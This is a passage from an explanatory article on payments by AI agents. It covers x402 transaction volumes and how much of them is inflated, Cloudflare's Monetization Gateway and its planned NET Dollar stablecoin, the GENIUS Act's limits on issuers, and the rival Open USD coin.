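Sites rarely used code 402 partly because of the cost of collecting the money. Stripe's standard American card fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to stock3's *Why Cloudflare Is Betting on Stablecoins for Agentic Payments*, so a seller would pay about 30 cents to collect a one-cent payment. Stablecoins have largely solved this problem for purchases of a cent or more.

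The other reason was the attention each purchase required from the buyer. Someone who took five seconds to decide on each one-cent purchase would need 83 minutes to spend $10, and most people value 83 minutes of their time at more than $10. Cloudflare responds with Cohen's point that making many small purchases is not a burden for bots.

This reply deals well with the effort of deciding, since the owner only sets a budget and software makes the other decisions. But the agent still has to judge whether a page is worth a cent before reading it, and it may judge badly. Software is also good at avoiding small charges, so agents may avoid many micropayments. A person might pay a cent rather than look for another source, while an agent can check twenty free sources first at almost no cost to its owner.

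InfoQ gives a different explanation for the failure of earlier schemes such as Flattr, which let readers send small sums to sites they liked: users had to opt in, and too few did. Cloudflare can make opting in easier for sites, because its customers can start charging by writing a rule, but it has less influence over buyers. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked why a bot would pay if the site serves the same pages free to people and can't tell bots from people. Two others disagreed, as Thompson and Prince had, about whether AI companies can do without paid content. The one who thought they couldn't cited programming documentation that agents consult daily. Prince's argument is strongest for material like this, which has no ready substitute.

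Anonymous payments also complicate accounting. Another commenter asked whom a company should invoice after 10,000 of them, and at what rate of value added tax. As of InfoQ's July 2026 article, neither Cloudflare nor AWS had an answer. European sellers in particular may have to know where a buyer is to work out the tax, so some would need to identify their customers even if they didn't otherwise want to.

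### How much agents have bought

Coinbase reports that x402 handled more than 169 million payments in its first year, between 590,000 buyers and 100,000 sellers. The payments appear on public blockchains, so outsiders have been able to check what activity makes up such totals, and most of it is not trade.

Ling and colleagues examined $44.1 million in payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, tracing where each wallet's money came from and where it went. They found that 21% of the payments verifiably went from a wallet back to itself or around a closed group of wallets. Another 64% passed between wallets in one linked group, and only 15% reached anyone outside. In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves, then all stopped within the same two seconds.

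Such payments cost little because the facilitator covers the network fee, and they help a service climb public rankings, which are ordered by number of transactions. Daily payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, though some of the operators were winding down their campaigns in the same weeks.

Some of the linked groups may be wallet companies moving money for real customers, so Ling and colleagues give a range for genuine trade. The minimum is $187,861, which demonstrably went from outside buyers to services listed in Coinbase's catalogue, and the maximum is $20.3 million, which includes everything not demonstrably fictitious. The true figure could be well above the minimum because many sellers may never have listed themselves in the catalogue.

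Their figures show that most sellers had earned little or nothing. The catalogue held 25,163 offers on Base but only 811 separate recipients for payment. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, 249 had earned at least $10 and 97 at least $100. Median lifetime earnings among the 624 were $3.96.

Other trackers also discard much of the raw total, with different rules:

- Visa and the data firm Artemis removed test payments and trades that wallets made with themselves, and counted $15.0 million up to April 2026 (Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*). A later count put the figure at $19 million, with about 4,000 wallets responsible for 90% of it, as The Defiant reported in *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.
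- The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs began with $52.7 million across three blockchains and kept $25.6 million as likely commerce. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, estimates that between 0.6% and 7.5% of that came from AI agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in about sixteen months.

Hodge's estimate may be too low. Scripts and agents leave the same payment records, so he counted only wallets whose payments varied in size, assuming that a real agent shops around. His count would exclude the travel agent above if it bought only one-cent flight records. But even counting the whole $25.6 million, the total is about $19 million a year, around one five-hundredth of the $10 billion a year that Prince hopes AI companies will pay for content.

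These counts all predate the Gateway's beta, so they describe the market Cloudflare is entering rather than its own results. They also leave out licensing deals that AI companies pay for by bank transfer. Lucas Shin, an engineer at a start-up in this field, told stock3 that most heavy users were developers and professionals who send agents to find sales leads or research companies. Stephanie Cohen likewise expects developers and AI companies to come first and consumers later.

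### Other ways for agents to pay

AWS added x402 charging to its content network in June 2026, two weeks before Cloudflare opened a waitlist for the Gateway. The feature was finished at launch and costs nothing beyond the normal price of AWS's web firewall. A site that already uses AWS has little reason to wait for the Gateway.

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo have a rival protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol, which also uses code 402. It accepts cards as well as stablecoins, and lets a buyer open a session and pay as it goes. Software written for it can also buy from x402 sellers, according to Cloudflare's developer guide *Agentic Payments*. The Machine Payments Protocol settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026. Cloudflare supports both protocols in its tools for building agents, so it does not depend on x402 becoming the dominant one.

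The card networks are strongest in larger purchases. Visa distinguishes between an agent that books a flight for someone, which can pay by card much as a person would, and software that buys data from other software for less than a dollar. The agent working for Prince's camera shopper would make both kinds of payment. It might pay a cent for each review it reads and then buy the camera with a card, so the shopper could dispute the charge if the camera never arrived. Visa and Mastercard each announced tools for card purchases by agents in April 2025.

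Mastercard is also moving into the small payments. Hunt (2026) reports in *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* that the company opened a service for payments between machines to a first group of developers in October 2026, after pilots with six firms, including Coinbase and Cloudflare. Cloudflare can collect payments for its customers by whichever method buyers prefer. In the Gateway's beta, buyers pay in USDC, although Cloudflare had announced its own dollar stablecoin a year earlier.

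## The NET Dollar stablecoin, announced in 2025

Cloudflare (2025) announced plans on 25 September for its own stablecoin, NET Dollar. NET is also the company's stock symbol. Cloudflare is not known to have launched the coin or dropped the plan since then. Meanwhile, it has built its payment products around coins that others issue.

### What Cloudflare announced

Cloudflare presented NET Dollar as money for software to spend. A personal agent could pay for the cheapest flight, or order an item the moment it went on sale. A company's agent could pay a supplier once delivery was confirmed. The coin would also help creators earn from original work, developers charge for their APIs, and AI companies pay the sources they rely on. Prince predicted a pay-per-use model, in contrast to the old one, which had run for decades "on ad platforms and bank transfers".

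A card can already pay for the flight, but not for a page priced at a fraction of a cent. The supplier's payment depends on the goods arriving, and *Stablecoins After GENIUS* (Liang and Neiman, 2026) lists such programmable payments among the advantages of stablecoins. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can release the money without anyone at a bank processing it, though somebody still has to confirm to the program that the goods have arrived.

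Cloudflare didn't name an issuer, a blockchain or a launch date. Prince wrote on X that the US dollar would fully collateralise the coin, according to The Block's *Cloudflare plans to launch stablecoin called NET Dollar* (2025). Cloudflare said on its website that the coin would be available "soon", Cointelegraph reported, but cautioned in the legal notice under its press release that the timing of NET Dollar's development, beta and general release might differ from its expectations.

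Without those details, nobody could judge how good the coin would be. The issuer holds the reserves and owes holders a dollar for each coin, so the coin is only as safe as the issuer. The blockchain largely determines how fast a payment moves and what it costs.

### Why Cloudflare might want its own coin

Cloudflare justified NET Dollar by saying that agents need payments that are instant, automatic and available anywhere in the world. These are reasons to use a stablecoin, but they do not explain why Cloudflare needed its own. USDC already offered most of these features in 2025, and x402 lets a seller specify which coin it accepts.

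Income is the obvious commercial reason for Cloudflare to issue NET Dollar, though the company did not mention it. Stablecoin issuers hold their reserves mainly in bank deposits and short-term government debt, and normally keep the interest (Riley, 2026, *Visa, Stripe and 140 others back new Open USD stablecoin*). At an interest rate of 4%, the reserves behind $1 billion of NET Dollar would earn $40 million a year.

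That income depends on how much money sits in wallets, and many tiny payments may require only a small balance. An agent that always held $10 would earn the issuer 40 cents a year, and Cloudflare would need 100 million such agents to hold $1 billion in reserves. If the whole $25.6 million that TRM Labs classed as likely x402 commerce had stayed in reserve for a year, it would have earned about $1 million. The appeal is the market's potential growth. The Block cites a forecast by Citi's analysts of $1.9 trillion in stablecoins by 2030, and 1% of that would earn $760 million a year at the same rate.

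Cloudflare may also have wanted more control, though it did not give this as a motive either. A company that uses USDC depends on Circle's terms and on the blockchains Circle supports. With its own coin, Cloudflare could set the terms itself, for example by charging nothing to convert NET Dollar back into ordinary dollars.

A new coin also starts at a serious disadvantage, because buyers and sellers have little reason to adopt it until enough of the other group does. When Cloudflare announced NET Dollar, $173 billion of Tether's USDT and $73.7 billion of USDC were already in circulation, according to Cointelegraph. Cloudflare could partly overcome this disadvantage by making NET Dollar the default for the many sites behind its network. But that would strengthen the complaint that it is becoming a gatekeeper, since it would then influence which money agents use as well as which agents sites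 trust.

### The GENIUS Act

The US GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, two months before the announcement, set federal rules for dollar stablecoins. Issuers need a regulator's approval and must hold at least one dollar in cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins. They must also publish a monthly breakdown of their reserves. The Act forbids them to pay people interest for holding the coin, so the income from the reserves stays with issuers and any businesses they share it with.

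Cloudflare faces an additional hurdle because it is a listed company that mainly sells security and network services. Under the Act, a public company that is not predominantly engaged in financial activities may not issue a stablecoin, either directly or through a subsidiary, without the unanimous approval of a three-member committee. The members are the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. Any one of them can therefore block an application. To approve it, they must find that:

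- The company's coin would not pose a material risk to the banking system, to financial stability or to the deposit insurance fund.
- The company will not use personal data from stablecoin payments to target advertising or rank content, or sell or share that data, unless the consumer consents or another law requires it.
- The company will not make customers buy its other paid products as a condition of using its stablecoin services.

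The limits on data and sales would affect Cloudflare in particular. A record of reliable payment could help a site decide whether to trust someone's agent, but Cloudflare would generally need the person's consent to share that record. Cloudflare also could not reserve NET Dollar for sites that pay for its network.

Cloudflare could avoid the vote by having a licensed partner issue the coin, hold the reserves and redeem the coins, while Cloudflare supplied the name and the customers. In September 2025, Cloudflare said it planned to "introduce" NET Dollar but did not say who would issue it, so its announcement allowed for such a partner. The company presumably knew about the restriction, since the Act was already law. But a partner would expect some of the interest and would have final control over the reserves, which weakens both of the likely reasons for having a coin.

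Whoever issued NET Dollar would also have to follow anti-money-laundering law, which means identifying the customers who buy coins from it or redeem them, and being able to freeze coins when a lawful order requires it. An x402 seller, though, can take money from an anonymous agent. Liang and Neiman see a trade-off in stablecoins generally, because the features that make them attractive for payments can also reduce protection for users, appeal to criminals and weaken the enforcement of sanctions.

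Regulators had until 18 July 2026 to write the detailed rules, but they were still finalising them in August, when Liang and Neiman published their paper. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after the regulators issue final rules if that is sooner. The restriction on companies like Cloudflare therefore did not apply immediately, and it cannot fully explain why NET Dollar did not launch in the months after the announcement. But Cloudflare would have had little reason to launch a coin that it might soon have to withdraw or hand to another issuer.

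### What Prince says blockchains lack

In May 2026 Prince described a technical obstacle in an interview with Bankless, a media company that covers cryptocurrency. Its article on the interview, *Can Crypto Save the Internet?*, lists NET Dollar as the coin in which payments would settle, underneath pay per crawl and x402. According to the article, the coin was still part of the plan eight months after the announcement.

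Prince said Cloudflare handles about 500 million requests per second and estimated that sites could charge for 1% to 10% of them, or 5 million to 50 million payments per second. Bitcoinist's *Cloudflare CEO Says Crypto Needs 100 Million TPS As AI Bots Surge* quotes his reply to developers who offer him 2 million transactions per second: "I think day one I need 10 million transactions per second." He then invited anyone who could build a blockchain that handles 100 million to call Cloudflare. Bankless says Tempo, Base and Circle's blockchain Arc are not yet fast enough.

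(Bankless also writes that 2 million is the speed of the fastest blockchain Prince has tested. In the passage that Bitcoinist quotes, he is repeating what developers say their systems can do, which is weaker evidence that any blockchain reaches even that speed.)

These numbers fit the $10 billion Prince wants AI companies to pay for content only if each payment is tiny. At a thousandth of a cent each, 10 million payments per second would total about $3.2 billion a year, and it would take about 32 million per second to reach $10 billion. At one cent each, 10 million per second would total more than $3 trillion a year, which is not a realistic market for web pages.

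Demand is also far below the level he describes. Coinbase reports 169 million payments in x402's first year, an average of between five and six per second. That rate would have to double about 21 times to reach 10 million per second. So blockchain speed is not limiting Cloudflare's current beta, though Prince is right that it would be a problem if charging became normal across the whole network.

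The requirement also holds only if every paid request needs its own transfer. Cloudflare's proposal for deferred payment, published in the same month as the NET Dollar announcement, would remove most of those transfers. If buyers settled once for every 10,000 requests, 10 million paid requests per second would need 1,000 transfers per second. Prince's very fast blockchain would matter most when sellers would not give buyers credit.

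NET Dollar would not solve the problem by itself, because a stablecoin moves no faster than the blockchain that records it. On Base, for example, it would face the same speed limits as USDC. Cloudflare would need a new kind of network, or a way to keep most payments off the blockchain, whichever coin it chose.

### Open USD and the choice of USDC

On 30 June 2026, a company called Open Standard announced Open USD, another possible substitute for NET Dollar. More than 140 businesses backed it, including Visa, Stripe, Mastercard, BlackRock, Google and Coinbase. Open Standard's chief executive, Zach Abrams, had co-founded Bridge, a stablecoin company that Stripe bought for $1.1 billion. Businesses can create and redeem Open USD without fees or volume limits, and partners receive most of the interest on the reserves after a management charge. Circle's shares fell about 13% after the announcement,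 Riley reports, which suggests that investors saw Open USD as a threat to USDC.

The next day, in Cloudflare's post announcing the Monetization Gateway, Lohe and colleagues gave "Open USD and USDC" as examples of stablecoins that can move tiny sums cheaply. They did not mention NET Dollar, even though Open USD had not launched either. Cloudflare may have lost interest in its own coin, or its engineers may just have had nothing new to report about it.

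It is unclear whether Cloudflare belongs to the consortium. A blog post naming the coin does not establish that Cloudflare is a partner. Neither Riley nor Stablecoin Insider's *Open USD (OUSD) Live* (2026) names it as one, but both give only part of the list, which had grown to more than 200 companies by the launch.

Membership would give Cloudflare much of what it could hope to gain from NET Dollar. It could receive a share of the interest without issuing a stablecoin, so it would not need the committee's unanimous vote. Abrams has also said that most of Open Standard's shares will go to partners over time, based on how much Open USD they bring into circulation and how much activity they generate, which could favor a company with Cloudflare's reach. But Cloudflare would have less control than it would over its own coin, because Coinbase, Mastercard, Shopify, Stripe and Visa are the founding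 shareholders and Open Standard plans a board of founding partners.

Open USD is also an example of how a licensed partner can work. Bridge issues the coin, while BlackRock, Lead Bank and other institutions hold the reserves. Cloudflare could make a similar arrangement for NET Dollar, but it would then have to persuade buyers and sellers to adopt its coin when many of the largest payment companies already support Open USD, a competitor.

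Open USD went live on 30 September 2026, the day Cloudflare began the Gateway's closed beta. Grigera Naón reported that Cloudflare chose USDC for the beta, with payments settling on Base. The timing may explain the choice, since Cloudflare could hardly have tested real payments in a coin that was not yet on sale. Cloudflare was also more likely to find buyers with USDC, which made up about a quarter of all stablecoins in April. Stablecoin Insider put the total supply of Open USD at about $832 million on 22 October, with only $90 million of it on Base.

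Choosing USDC should not prevent Cloudflare from adding Open USD or NET Dollar later, because x402 is not tied to one coin. Buyers would still need wallets that hold the new coin, and sellers would need a way to turn it into money they can spend.
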